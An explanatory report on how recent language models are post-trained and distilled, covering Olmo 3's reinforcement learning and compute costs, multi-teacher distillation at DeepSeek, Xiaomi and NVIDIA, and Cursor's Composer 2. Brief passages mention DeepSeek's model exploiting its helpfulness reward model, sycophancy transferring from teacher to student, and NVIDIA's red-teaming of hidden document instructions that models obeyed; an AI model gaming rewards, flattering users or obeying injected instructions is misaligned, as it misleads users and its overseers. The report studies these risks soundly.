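Suppose the model attempts a mathematics problem eight times and gets it right twice, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Subtracting the average reward of 0.25 gives each right rollout an advantage of +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. Training then makes every token in the right rollouts more probable and every token in the wrong ones less probable. All tokens in a rollout get the same advantage, whether they belong to the decisive step or a digression, because the reward depends only on the final answer.

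If all eight rollouts are right, or all wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. The team therefore dropped these groups and drew new problems to replace them. For the 7B model, they also removed, before training, any problem the starting model solved more than five times out of eight.

Original GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, a step Ettinger and colleagues left out. Division would triple the advantages in a group with one success in eight, where the standard deviation is about 0.33, but only double them in a group with four, where it is 0.5. It would therefore give extra weight, for no good reason, to problems the model nearly always fails or nearly always solves.

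The Olmo 3 team also removed the KL penalty, and they report that training stayed stable and the model did not over-exploit its rewards. They kept PPO's limit on the size of each update but loosened it slightly. Without the penalty, nothing in the objective ties the model to the DPO model it started from, so how much of the earlier behaviour survives depends on the data and the length of the run. The mix of tasks provides some protection. When the team trained a 7B model only on tasks with precise constraints, its constraint score rose but its chat score fell. Training on the full mix raised the constraint score by the same amount and kept the chat score high.

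### What each stage added

These are the 32B models' scores after each stage. Olmo 3.1 Think extends the first Think release's reinforcement learning from 750 steps to 2,300.

| Test | Think: SFT | Think: DPO | Think: RLVR (3.0) | Think: longer RLVR (3.1) | Instruct: SFT | Instruct: DPO | Instruct: RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 | 8.2 | 23.3 | 57.9 |
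| OMEGA (varied mathematics) | 43.1 | 45.2 | 50.6 | 53.4 | 15.5 | 33.3 | 42.2 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 70.5 | 74.5 | 76.0 | 80.1 | 30.6 | 51.1 | 61.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 | 83.3 | 35.4 | 49.6 | 54.7 |
| IFEval (precise constraints) | 83.9 | 80.6 | 89.0 | 93.8 | 87.7 | 87.3 | 88.8 |
| IFBench (less familiar constraints) | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 | 29.7 | 36.3 | 39.7 |
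| MMLU (exam questions) | 85.3 | 85.2 | 85.4 | 86.4 | 79.0 | 81.9 | 80.9 |
| PopQA (factual recall) | 33.1 | 37.0 | 31.9 | 30.9 | 23.7 | 28.5 | 25.0 |
| AlpacaEval (chat, with a model as judge) | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 | 42.2 | 69.7 | 59.8 |
| Safety | 64.8 | 65.3 | 68.8 | 83.6 | 92.1 | 88.9 | 89.5 |

Morrison and colleagues say that, across both sizes, RLVR improved Think over DPO by 8 to 13 points on instruction following and 5 to 6 on complex reasoning. The scores match the first range, but some of the reasoning gains were below the second. OMEGA rose by 5.4 points for the 32B model and 4.5 for the 7B, and ZebraLogic by 5.9 points for the 7B but only 1.5 for the first 32B release. The largest gains came on skills that the rewards trained directly, since the training prompts used the same kinds of constraints as IFEval and the training mix included the OMEGA benchmark's own training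 problems.

Some of DPO's gains did not last. The 32B Think model gained 9.5 points on AlpacaEval from DPO, then lost about half of them in the first run of RLVR and the rest in the longer run. Its gain in factual recall also disappeared. DPO still helped the stages after it. On the 7B model, SFT followed by RLVR averaged 71.9, and adding DPO between them raised the average to 74.1. Each model was evaluated only once, but the advantage appeared on most of the tests.

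Instruct started from the thinking SFT stage, whose final 32B model scored 66.2 on AIME 2025. In the Instruct column, the score was 8.2 after a second round of SFT on direct answers, and DPO and RLVR then raised it to 57.9. Because the score recovered so quickly, the second round of SFT probably taught the model to stop working problems out at length rather than erasing its mathematical ability. The later stages, which rewarded correct answers, probably restored some of that longer working. A low score after tuning can therefore mean that the model has stopped using an ability that a later layer can revive.

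The longer run of RLVR raised Think's safety score by almost 15 points, although its prompts covered only mathematics, code, precise instructions and general chat. The training data does not readily explain this gain. The tests could also miss other side effects that they were not designed to detect, such as a readiness to agree with users who are wrong.

Olmo 3 also provides evidence on whether tuning adds abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable. On AIME problems, the 7B model after DPO stayed ahead of the SFT model even when both had 32 attempts, so DPO did more than turn occasional successes into regular ones. When the team applied RLVR directly to the 7B base model, without SFT or DPO, its success within 32 attempts also rose. As a control, they rewarded responses at random, and scores stayed flat or fell. Random rewards have improved other models, apparently by bringing out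 memorised test answers, so this control makes memorisation an unlikely explanation for Olmo 3's gains. It is still unclear how new the abilities are, because the base model had already trained on billions of tokens of reasoning.

### What each stage cost

Morrison and colleagues count cost in GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is an hour's use of one of the specialised chips that train models (here Nvidia's H100). They also estimate energy, by measuring the chips' power and roughly doubling it to cover the rest of the data centre. For the final runs of the 32B model:

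| Stage | GPU-hours | Energy (kWh) |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 1,050,287 | 1,422,705 |
| Midtraining (two runs) | 29,058 | 40,543 |
| Long-context extension | 23,497 | 26,559 |
| Thinking SFT (two runs) | 18,070 | 24,864 |
| **Shared base, total** | **1,120,912** | **1,514,671** |
| Think: DPO | 661 | 499 |
| Think: RLVR | 95,900 | 97,965 |
| **Think post-training, total** | **96,561** | **98,464** |
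| Instruct: SFT | 647 | 875 |
| Instruct: DPO | 775 | 441 |
| Instruct: RLVR | 5,706 | 4,343 |
| **Instruct post-training, total** | **7,128** | **5,659** |

The shared base here includes the thinking SFT that both Think and Instruct build on. Think's remaining post-training took 8.6% as many GPU-hours as that base, and Instruct's took 0.6%. Counting the thinking SFT as post-training raises these figures to 10.4% and 2.3%.

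DPO took only 661 GPU-hours for Think and added 6 points in programming and 4.5 in competition mathematics. RLVR took 145 times as many GPU-hours. Think's post-training used 17 times as much energy as Instruct's, and nearly all of the difference came from RLVR. Producing the rollouts accounted for 87% of Think's total.

Rollouts take a lot of computing time because the model has to generate them one token at a time. In SFT or DPO, the text already exists, so the program can process all its tokens at once. Think's rollouts averaged more than 10,000 tokens and could run to 32,768, and the model generated many of them for every update. The Think run trained on about 18.7 billion tokens of rollouts, compared with 564 million for Instruct. In a typical step, generating the rollouts took about 1,000 seconds and training on them took 125. The training chips were idle three-quarters of the time,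 even though the team had assigned two and a half times as many chips to generating rollouts.

Better software greatly reduced this bill. In the older system, a group of chips had to wait for the longest rollout in its batch to finish, which would have wasted up to 54% of the computing. The new system starts another rollout as soon as one ends, and it updates the weights without stopping the rollouts in progress. These and other engineering changes more than tripled the speed.

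The Think figure is uncertain because Morrison and colleagues do not say which release they counted. Their 95,900 GPU-hours of RLVR would occupy the run's 224 chips for about 18 days, but Ettinger and colleagues give about 5 days for the first Think release and a further 21 for Olmo 3.1. Over all 26 days, the reinforcement learning behind Olmo 3.1 Think would come to about 140,000 GPU-hours, or 12% of the shared base.

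### The experiments behind the final runs

These figures cover only the runs that produced the released models. Morrison and colleagues also counted development compute, which made up 6.85 million of the 8.34 million GPU-hours (82.2%) for the two model sizes combined.

| Stage (both sizes, all variants) | Final runs | With development | Development share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 1,284,762 | 4,074,452 | 68.5% |
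| Midtraining, long context and data mixing | 62,183 | 2,481,054 | 97.5% |
| SFT | 21,293 | 299,635 | 92.9% |
| DPO | 1,947 | 67,269 | 97.1% |
| RLVR | 115,142 | 1,412,630 | 91.9% |
| Total | 1,485,329 | 8,335,040 | 82.2% |

Pretraining spent the smallest share of its GPU-hours on development because its final runs are so large. Every stage of post-training spent more than 91% of its GPU-hours on development. DPO took about 34 hours of experiments for each hour of a final run. In an earlier study of models with a simpler pipeline, Morrison and other colleagues had put development at about half of the total. They attribute the rise to the number of stages, each with its own data and settings to test.

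SFT, DPO and RLVR make up 9% of the GPU-hours in the final runs, but 21% when development is included. Pretraining's share falls from 86% to 49%. Post-training and its experiments took 1.78 million GPU-hours, more than the final runs of both shared base models combined.

This accounting excludes another 4.9 million GPU-hours that the team used to generate and filter data for post-training. Those hours ran on slower chips at a government supercomputer, so they can't be compared directly with the training hours, but the emissions can. Data generation released an estimated 675 tonnes of carbon dioxide, slightly more than the 647 tonnes from all the final runs. The accounts also exclude the training of QwQ, Qwen3, DeepSeek R1 and the OpenAI models, whose outputs went into almost every stage. In the formula for cost per query, part of the fixed cost of those teachers counts towards Olmo 3's, although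 the Allen Institute did not pay for their training.

A research institute might experiment more than a business would. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) examined whether this was true of three companies. MiniMax and Z.ai, both Chinese, disclosed their R&D compute spending when they went public in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of the companies' final runs from the size of their published models and the price of renting chips. Final runs made up 22.6% of this spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. An earlier estimate for OpenAI in 2024 was 9.6%.

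Olmo 3's final runs, at 17.8% of GPU-hours, fall within this range, but the companies' figures are in dollars, and their research spending includes basic research and models they never released. These figures also have wide margins of error. MiniMax's share, for example, drops to about 12% without one video model whose training cost is very uncertain. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs, so their share of calculations would be smaller than their share of spending. Morrison and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from the same point, which appears to be a mistake.

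A company that follows others might be expected to skip many of these experiments. MiniMax's higher share for final runs fits this, but Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, and Denain and Wu think three companies are too few to settle the question. Epoch AI, the research group that published their estimate, has argued elsewhere that such companies don't learn enough from their rivals to avoid the cost of experiments.

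### For whom the later layers are cheap

Ettinger and colleagues price an H100 at $2 an hour. At that rate, the final runs of the 32B shared base cost about $2.2 million, Think's post-training $193,000 and Instruct's $14,000. Anyone can download the base and the post-training data, so a company that repeated the published Instruct recipe exactly would pay only the $14,000, or 1.4 cents per query over a million queries. The Think recipe would cost about 19 cents per query, and the company would also pay to generate a long thinking trace each time.

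The recipe is cheap to repeat because the Allen Institute already paid for the experiments behind it. The institute's post-training cost about $3.6 million including those experiments, but again excluding data generation. A company that wanted a model with different behaviour would need to run some experiments of its own. The institute used nearly 13 GPU-hours in post-training for every GPU-hour in a final run, and at that rate the $14,000 would become about $180,000. Most companies would save money by trying fewer variations and testing the result less thoroughly, but they would be more likely to miss side effects.

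## DeepSeek, MiMo and Nemotron: training specialists and distilling them into one model

Olmo 3 learned much of its reasoning by imitating traces written by other developers' models, which is the simplest form of distillation. Developers also use distillation to transfer a large model's abilities to a small one and to combine several specialised versions of a model into one. These uses differ in what the student model copies and whether the teacher or the student writes the training text.

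### Copying text and matching probabilities

The easiest way to distil a teacher model is to train the student on the teacher's responses with SFT. This needs only the text, so it works even when a developer can reach the teacher only through a paid online service. *Stepwise-Querying* (2026) applies this method to reasoning. The teachers, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.2, write a short solution and then expand it, and the student learns from the expanded text without access to the teachers' hidden reasoning.

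A teacher model's text leaves out much of what the model computed. Suppose the teacher is writing an email to a stranger, and the probabilities it gives for the first word are 49% for "Dear", 49% for "Hello" and 2% for "Oi". The finished email shows only the word it picked. A student trained only on the text would need hundreds of emails to learn the proportions, but a student trained on the teacher's probabilities can learn them from one email.

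A developer can also soften the probabilities with a setting called temperature, T. The program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales them to add up to 1. At T = 2, the three probabilities become 45%, 45% and 9%, so the student learns more from the teacher's less likely choices. In *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA describes using T = 2 to train a small add-on that drafts several tokens ahead for the main model to check. NVIDIA multiplied the loss by T² to offset the higher temperature, which shrinks the gradient by roughly that factor.

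The loss is usually a KL divergence, which depends on which model comes first. If p is the teacher's probability for a token and q the student's, then

forward KL = sum over tokens of p × log(p / q)

reverse KL = sum over tokens of q × log(q / p)

A small student often can't match its teacher exactly, and then the two measures favour different compromises, as two imperfect students show:

| | "Dear" | "Hello" | "Oi" | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
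|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0 | 0 |
| Student A | 30% | 30% | 40% | 0.42 | 0.90 |
| Student B | 97% | 1% | 2% | 1.57 | 0.62 |

Forward KL weights each error by the teacher's probabilities, so it penalises Student B heavily for almost never writing "Hello". Reverse KL uses the student's own probabilities as weights, and penalises Student A for writing "Oi" so often. Training on forward KL tends to preserve the teacher's variety but allow some bad output, while reverse KL tends to produce a student with less varied output and fewer oddities. SFT on the teacher's text is equivalent to training on forward KL, because its average loss is the forward KL plus a constant that doesn't depend on the student.

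### Letting the student write

When a student trains on a teacher's text, every token it predicts follows words the teacher chose, but in use it has to continue its own words. If it has a one-in-a-thousand chance at each token of making a mistake the teacher would never make, a 1,000-token answer has a 63% chance of containing at least one, and a 10,000-token thinking trace almost certainly contains several. After a mistake, the student has to continue a kind of text that its training never included, and it may be unable to recover. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) calls this problem exposure bias.

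On-policy distillation deals with exposure bias by having the student write and the teacher mark:

1. The student writes a response to a prompt.
2. The teacher processes the response in a single pass, which gives the probability it would have assigned to each token the student chose.
3. For each token, the program computes an advantage, log(teacher's probability / student's probability).
4. A gradient step makes tokens with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. The student then writes new responses, and the cycle repeats.

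If Student A writes "Dear", the advantage is log(0.49 / 0.30), or +0.49. If it writes "Oi", the advantage is log(0.02 / 0.40), or −3.0. Averaged over everything Student A might write, the advantage is −0.90, the negative of the reverse KL in the table. Raising the average advantage therefore lowers the reverse KL on text the student writes itself, which is the kind of text it will have to continue once deployed.

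On-policy distillation scores each token, whereas the RLVR used for Olmo 3 gives a whole rollout a single score. On-policy distillation also doesn't need an answer key, so it can cover tasks that no program can check, but it requires training a good teacher first.

### DeepSeek-R1: a large model teaches small ones

DeepSeek-R1, from January 2025, relied on the older method of copying text. DeepSeek built it on V3-Base, a model with 671 billion parameters that uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. R1-Zero, DeepSeek's first attempt with reinforcement learning alone, wrote reasoning that was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe how they then trained R1 in four stages:

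1. SFT on thousands of examples of reasoning in a readable, conversational style.
2. Reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and logic, with a bonus for keeping to one language.
3. SFT on about 800,000 examples. Some 600,000 were reasoning traces, mostly sampled from the stage 2 model, and the team kept only those that reached correct answers. The other 200,000 covered tasks such as writing, translation and factual questions.
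4. Reinforcement learning on a mixture of reasoning and general requests, with reward models scoring helpfulness and safety.

| Test | R1-Zero | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 (R1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 64.6 | 65.9 |
| Aider (editing code) | 12.2 | 6.7 | 25.6 | 44.8 | 53.3 |
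| IFEval (precise constraints) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval (chat, with a model as judge) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |

For stage 3, DeepSeek started again from V3-Base instead of continuing from the stage 2 model. Anything learned in the first run of reinforcement learning could therefore reach R1 only through the 800,000 examples, yet the mathematics score still rose. DeepSeek also discarded traces that mixed languages or were hard to read before training the next model on the rest.

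In stage 4, DeepSeek used the preference rewards only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps. With more of this training, the model began to exploit the helpfulness reward model, and its reward kept rising while its programming got worse.

DeepSeek then used the same 800,000 examples to train six smaller Qwen and Llama models by SFT, without reinforcement learning. For comparison, it ran reinforcement learning directly on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model for more than 10,000 steps.

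| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA (graduate-level science) | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Distilled Llama 70B | 70.0 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| Distilled Qwen 32B | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Distilled Qwen 14B | 69.7 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Distilled Llama 8B | 50.4 | 49.0 | 39.6 |
| Distilled Qwen 7B | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Distilled Qwen 1.5B | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Qwen 32B, reinforcement learning only | 47.0 | 55.0 | 40.2 |

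Distillation beat direct reinforcement learning by more than 25 points on AIME. A likely reason is that a smaller base model seldom produces the long, self-correcting solutions that R1 writes, so reinforcement learning has few of them to reinforce. DeepSeek's early attempts at reinforcement learning on models of 7 and 16 billion parameters did not meaningfully improve AIME scores, and the models began to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. However, the comparison favors distillation because it leaves out the work of training R1. DeepSeek also tested only one recipe for direct reinforcement learning on the 32B model. Guo and colleagues conclude that distillation is economical, but going beyond the limits of human intelligence may still require stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning.

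DeepSeek put the cost of training R1 at $294,000, assuming a rent of $2 an hour for each Nvidia H800 chip. R1-Zero accounts for $202,000 of this, creating SFT data for $10,000 and R1 itself for $82,000. The R1-Zero figure is consistent with the hardware described, since 512 chips running for 198 hours come to about 101,000 GPU-hours. The total covers only the training done on top of V3-Base. It excludes the pretraining of V3-Base on 14.8 trillion tokens and the earlier trial runs on a smaller model.

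DeepSeek gives no cost for the students in that total, but we can estimate it roughly. The 800,000 examples contain about 4.3 billion tokens, and each student trained on them two or three times. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token. If a GPU performs 400 trillion operations a second, training the 7B student would take 250 to 380 GPU-hours, or $500 to $750 at DeepSeek's rental price.

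### Many teachers for one student

R1's successors had to be good at a wider range of tasks, including searching the web, repairing software and using tools over many steps. Training for all of these in one run of reinforcement learning causes what Xiaomi calls a see-saw effect, in which one skill improves as another gets worse. DeepSeek addressed this in V3.2 (December 2025) by training six specialists. According to Lambert and Timbers, it then distilled them into one model by SFT and finished with a single run of reinforcement learning on mixed tasks.

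A month later, Xiaomi replaced the SFT step with on-policy distillation from several teachers. Its MiMo-V2-Flash has 309 billion parameters, of which 15 billion work on each token. Xiaomi first gave the base model general SFT, then trained separate specialists by reinforcement learning in areas such as mathematics, programming, search and safety. Finally, one student wrote responses to prompts from all these areas, and the specialist for each prompt's area marked the response token by token. The program could add an ordinary reward for the final result to the teacher's marks:

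advantage of a token = log(teacher's probability / student's probability) + α × advantage from the final result

where α sets how much the final result counts. If no specialist was better than the student in some area, the student's own earlier version served as the teacher there.

| Test | Student before | Best teacher | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
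| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 77.5 | 82.6 | 83.2 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 |
| BrowseComp (difficult web research) | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 |
| Arena-Hard (difficult prompts) | 50.0 | 50.0 (itself) | 54.1 |
| Arena-Hard (creative writing) | 90.1 | 90.1 (itself) | 86.2 |

The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* claims that the method preserves the strongest teacher's peak performance in every domain, but its results don't quite support this. The student matched or beat its best teacher on eight of twelve tests. In web research, however, it closed less than a third of the gap to its teacher, and its creative writing got worse even though it was its own teacher in that domain.

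DeepSeek adopted the method for V4 in April 2026, with more than ten teachers. NVIDIA also used more than ten teachers for Nemotron 3 Ultra in June, and ran the process twice. After the first round, it trained new specialists from the improved student and used them alongside the earlier ones as teachers for the second round.

### How much of the teacher to match

DeepSeek changed the calculation as well as the number of teachers. In Xiaomi's version, the student learns only about the token it happens to write. For Student A, the signal would be +0.49 after "Dear" and −3.0 after "Oi", so it varies widely even though its average is right. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) attributes unstable training to this noise. DeepSeek therefore computed the reverse KL exactly at each position, over the whole vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens.

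Storing that many probabilities for every position and teacher would take an enormous amount of memory. DeepSeek instead stored the output of each teacher's last internal layer and recomputed the probabilities from it when needed. For a model the size of V4-Pro, that output is 7,168 numbers per position. DeepSeek also sorted the training examples by teacher, so that each chip had to hold only one teacher's output layer at a time.

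NVIDIA tried matching more of the teacher's probabilities and found no improvement, with consistently worse results on some multi-step tasks, such as command-line work. Its developers suspect that a teacher's probabilities become unreliable when the student has written something the teacher never would, and that copying all of them adds noise. The *OvisOCR3 Technical Report* (2026) describes the opposite result for a text-recognition model. Its 0.8-billion-parameter student, distilled from several 4-billion-parameter teachers, did better when it matched several candidate tokens at each position than when it learned only from the one it wrote. *Micius-Flash* (2026) describes another variant, which uses forward KL on the teacher's 32 most likely tokens and groups the rest together.

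These teams worked with different models and tasks, so their results don't contradict each other, but there is no agreed best loss. A very small student may gain more from seeing how its teachers score the alternatives, while a large one that already resembles its teachers may need only their scores for its own choices.

### What passes from teacher to student

NVIDIA's results show which abilities the method transfers well. The last column gives the share of the gap between student and teacher that distillation closed.

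| Test | Student before | After two rounds | Teacher | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 44.5 | 54.0 | 50.0 | 173% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 65.8 | 71.7 | 72.5 | 88% |
| GDPval (professional office work) | 28.9 | 46.7 | 49.5 | 86% |
| OmniScience (avoiding false answers) | 46.3 | 78.7 | 87.0 | 80% |
| BrowseComp (difficult web research) | 31.0 | 44.4 | 51.0 | 67% |
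| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 87.4 | 89.0 | 92.4 | 32% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 25.6 | 26.7 | 32.1 | 17% |

Reasoning transferred least. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* attributes this to the reasoning teacher's further SFT on traces from DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which the student hadn't seen. The student rarely wrote the kind of solution the teacher had learned, so the teacher had few chances to reward it. MiMo's weak result in web research fits this explanation, because its best teacher there had also gained its advantage from SFT. On-policy distillation seems to work well for changing how often a model does things it can already do, but much less well for teaching it something it would hardly ever try.

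NVIDIA avoided part of the problem with a warm-up, a very light round of SFT on the teachers' data before the student began generating text. The warm-up raised the final score from 33.0 to 44.4 on BrowseComp and from 35.3 to 46.7 on GDPval, but made almost no difference on Humanity's Last Exam (26.3 without it and 26.7 with it). NVIDIA's comparison doesn't include a score for the warm-up alone, so some of the improvement on the first two tests may come directly from copying the teachers' text.

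The OmniScience result matters for safety. NVIDIA trained one teacher to decline to answer when unsure, and the student learned most of that caution. If such habits transfer easily because the student already shows them sometimes, unwanted habits, such as flattering the user, should transfer just as easily from a teacher that has them.

NVIDIA also trained a teacher to ignore malicious instructions hidden in documents it reads while working. To make the training difficult, one model kept rewriting each hidden instruction until another model obeyed it, and NVIDIA kept only the attacks that worked. Having a separate teacher for this lets a safety team work independently of the people training other skills. But only one teacher marks each response, and when the student is writing software, that teacher is the programming specialist. The student will resist hidden instructions there only if the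 programming specialist also resists them or the student generalises what it learned on other prompts.

Text is easier to check than a teacher's scores. A developer who distils by SFT, as DeepSeek did with R1, can search a fixed set of examples before training. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher scores it, so reading the text reveals more about the student's habits than the teacher's. Inspecting text can also miss some traits, because they can pass to the student through data that appears unrelated to them.

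### Labs that took other routes

Several developers built competitive models without on-policy distillation from many teachers. Lambert and Timbers describe two such models from early 2026. Z.ai trained GLM-5 with reinforcement learning first for reasoning, then for tasks with tools and finally for general use, with distillation between the stages. Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2.5 with SFT on text, followed by reinforcement learning on text and images together.

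Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1*, from June 2026, is closer to R1. Microsoft trained three specialists by reinforcement learning, one for science and mathematics, one for programming with tools, and one for helpfulness and safety. It combined them into one model by SFT on their traces, then finished with a short run of reinforcement learning. In that run the model trains on text it generates itself, which should correct some of the exposure bias from SFT. Microsoft had to keep some mathematics and programming in the final run because the model's reasoning otherwise slowly got worse.

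Microsoft also used SFT on a model's own earlier traces to restart training after a crash or to transfer what the model had learned to a newer base model. About a million traces were enough to match the teacher. Using many more made the student's output less varied, which reduced exploration in later reinforcement learning. Traces from several late checkpoints worked better than traces from only the last one. Including traces with wrong answers made little difference.

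MAI-Thinking-1 scored 97.0 on AIME 2025, compared with 94.1 for MiMo-V2-Flash, but Microsoft's model is more than three times as large, so the scores are little evidence of which method works better. NVIDIA doesn't use the many-teacher method for all its models. According to *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), it distilled four specialists into the Super model in October but skipped that stage for Lightning.

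### What distillation saves

Distillation can lower the marginal cost of every query when the student is smaller than its teacher. The saving depends on how many parameters each model uses per token. R1 uses 37 billion, so the distilled 32B Qwen model does nearly as much arithmetic per token, although it needs only about a twentieth of the memory for its weights. The 7B student does about a fifth of the arithmetic. If R1 cost a hypothetical one cent per query and the 7B student a fifth of that, the savings would cover the upper estimate of $750 for training the student after about 94,000 queries, provided the customer can accept its weaker answers.

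The many-teacher method usually helps by letting a company run one model instead of ten, without having to decide which specialist should answer each request. MiMo's and Nemotron's students are as large as their specialists, so each query still takes about as much compute. OvisOCR3's student is a fifth the size of each teacher, so it also reduces the compute per query.

Training specialists also saves time, because separate teams can work in parallel. Lambert and Timbers give this as one reason the method spread. The method doesn't necessarily reduce the upfront computing, which now includes training ten or more teachers and distilling them into the final model. But a model finished sooner can serve more queries before a rival overtakes it.

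The distillation stage can also use fewer rollouts than reinforcement learning. In its main reinforcement learning run, NVIDIA used 8,192 rollouts per update, with 16 attempts at each problem. In distillation it used 1,024, one for each prompt, and extra attempts brought no benefit. However, the distillation rollouts could be three times as long, and each also needed a pass through a teacher. The stage still takes a lot of hardware, and NVIDIA ran it on 128 nodes of its GB200 chips for Nemotron 3.5 Super.

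### Distilling a competitor's model

A company that distils a rival's model benefits from that model without paying the fixed cost of developing it. Often the rival has made this possible by publishing the model's weights. NVIDIA trained *Nemotron 3 Ultra* on text from open models by DeepSeek, Z.ai, MiniMax, Alibaba and OpenAI, and it cut one public collection of about 97,000 research sessions to 21,700 because it couldn't use the rest commercially. Any habit in DeepSeek-V4-Pro's reasoning traces could therefore have passed to NVIDIA's reasoning teacher, and through it to an NVIDIA product.

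The dispute is about distilling models whose owners keep the weights private and don't consent. In 2026, Anthropic accused competitors of doing this to its Claude models. Outsiders can't easily judge such accusations from a model's behaviour alone, because a model can learn from another's answers by accident. Guo and colleagues write that they pretrained V3-Base only on ordinary web pages and e-books and did not deliberately add text from OpenAI's models. But they found that some of the web pages contained a significant number of answers from OpenAI's models, and they accept that V3-Base may have learned from them indirectly. Hiding a model's reasoning doesn't fully prevent distillation, since methods such as *Stepwise-Querying* need only the visible solution.

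Microsoft says it used no third-party distillation for MAI-Thinking-1. It left text generated by language models out of pretraining, tried to remove such text from the sources it collected, and began reinforcement learning with a model that had not been trained on reasoning traces. Its reason is that "capabilities should be learned, not inherited", and it argues that distilled abilities are quicker to acquire but harder to steer and less robust in long training.

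The model's results support part of this. Human raters preferred MAI-Thinking-1 to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 49% to 45%, but preferred the stronger Claude Opus 4.6 to MAI-Thinking-1 by 52% to 43%. A company with enough computing power can evidently reach that level without training on a rival's outputs. To show that distillation makes a model harder to steer, Microsoft would have to compare MAI-Thinking-1 with a distilled model built on the same base.

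## Cursor's Composer: adapting an open model to programming

A developer who continues training a model's published weights starts with everything the model has learned, whereas training on the model's answers passes on only what appears in those answers. The software company Cursor built Composer 2, a programming model it released in March 2026, by further training Moonshot AI's open model Kimi K2.5. Kimi K2.5 has 1.04 trillion parameters and uses 32 billion of them for each token.

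Cursor makes a program for writing software with AI agents. Given a request, its model Composer 2 reads and edits files, runs commands, and searches the code or the web, sometimes over hundreds of steps, before returning a set of changes. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Cursor trained the open model Kimi K2.5 further on code and then trained it with reinforcement learning in a copy of Cursor's own product.

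### Choosing a base

Cursor compared three open models on tests of its own.

| Model | Coding knowledge (higher is better) | Error in reconstructing edited files (lower is better) | Error in predicting Cursor's code (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 83.2% | 86 | 13.81 million |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 68.9% | 66 | 11.75 million |
| GLM-5 | 79.2% | 92 | 14.11 million |

The knowledge questions came from moments when earlier Composer models had to look something up. In the second test, the model had to reproduce a file after a long series of edits, and its score is the average number of characters by which its version was off. The third score is the ordinary pretraining loss, summed over Cursor's private code.

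Kimi K2.5 scored highest only on the knowledge test, and DeepSeek V3.2 scored highest on the other two. Cursor chose Kimi for its general strength and because it ran efficiently on the company's systems. The team ignored tests of agent work because, in its experience, reinforcement learning changes those abilities so much that the base model's score is a poor predictor of the final result. On this view, a product's knowledge and memory for long texts come mainly from the base model, while the way it carries out tasks comes mainly from later layers.

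### Continued pretraining on code

Continued pretraining gives an existing model more of the next-token training that produces a base model, using text from one domain. Cursor used mostly code. Most of the computing was spent on passages of up to 32,000 tokens. A shorter phase extended the length to 256,000 tokens, enough for many files at once, and a short round of SFT on selected programming tasks followed. Throughout, the team measured the model's prediction error on Cursor's own code. Each doubling of training lowered the error by roughly the same amount, so each further improvement of that size took about twice as much training as the one before.

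Cursor calls Kimi K2.5 its base model, but Moonshot had already trained it with SFT and reinforcement learning. Composer 2 may therefore have inherited behaviors from Moonshot's post-training as well as from its pretraining.

The team tested whether models that predict code better are also better at repairing it, using Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, a much smaller model from Alibaba. It made three versions with increasing amounts of continued pretraining, each amount a fixed multiple of the one before. All three then went through the same brief SFT and the same reinforcement learning. Versions with lower prediction error after SFT earned higher reward after a fixed number of reinforcement-learning steps.

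In *A technical report on Composer 2*, Cursor's summary of the work, Rush writes that better knowledge in the base model "reliably" translates into a better agent. Three versions of one small model are weak evidence that the effect is reliable. The comparison also stopped after a fixed number of steps, so the extra pretraining may have given only a head start that a longer run would have erased. The direction of the result is still plausible, because a model that knows the relevant code library should find more solutions for reinforcement learning to reinforce.

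### Reinforcement learning inside a copy of the product

The software around an agent, called its harness, gives the model instructions and tools and carries out its commands. A model that works well in one harness may do worse in another, so Cursor trained Composer 2 in the harness its customers use. However, it removed some tools and checked tool calls more strictly than in the product, to encourage more precise habits. Each attempt at a task ran on a separate virtual machine with a full development environment, and a duplicate of Cursor's servers supplied tools that needed outside services, such as code search. A filter on internet traffic limited what the agent could do to the outside world.

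The model made a group of attempts at each task. As with Olmo 3, an attempt's advantage was its reward minus the group's average. The reward depended on whether the code was correct, how concise it was and whether it followed good engineering practice. The model never trained on the same task twice, and the team favoured harder tasks as training went on.

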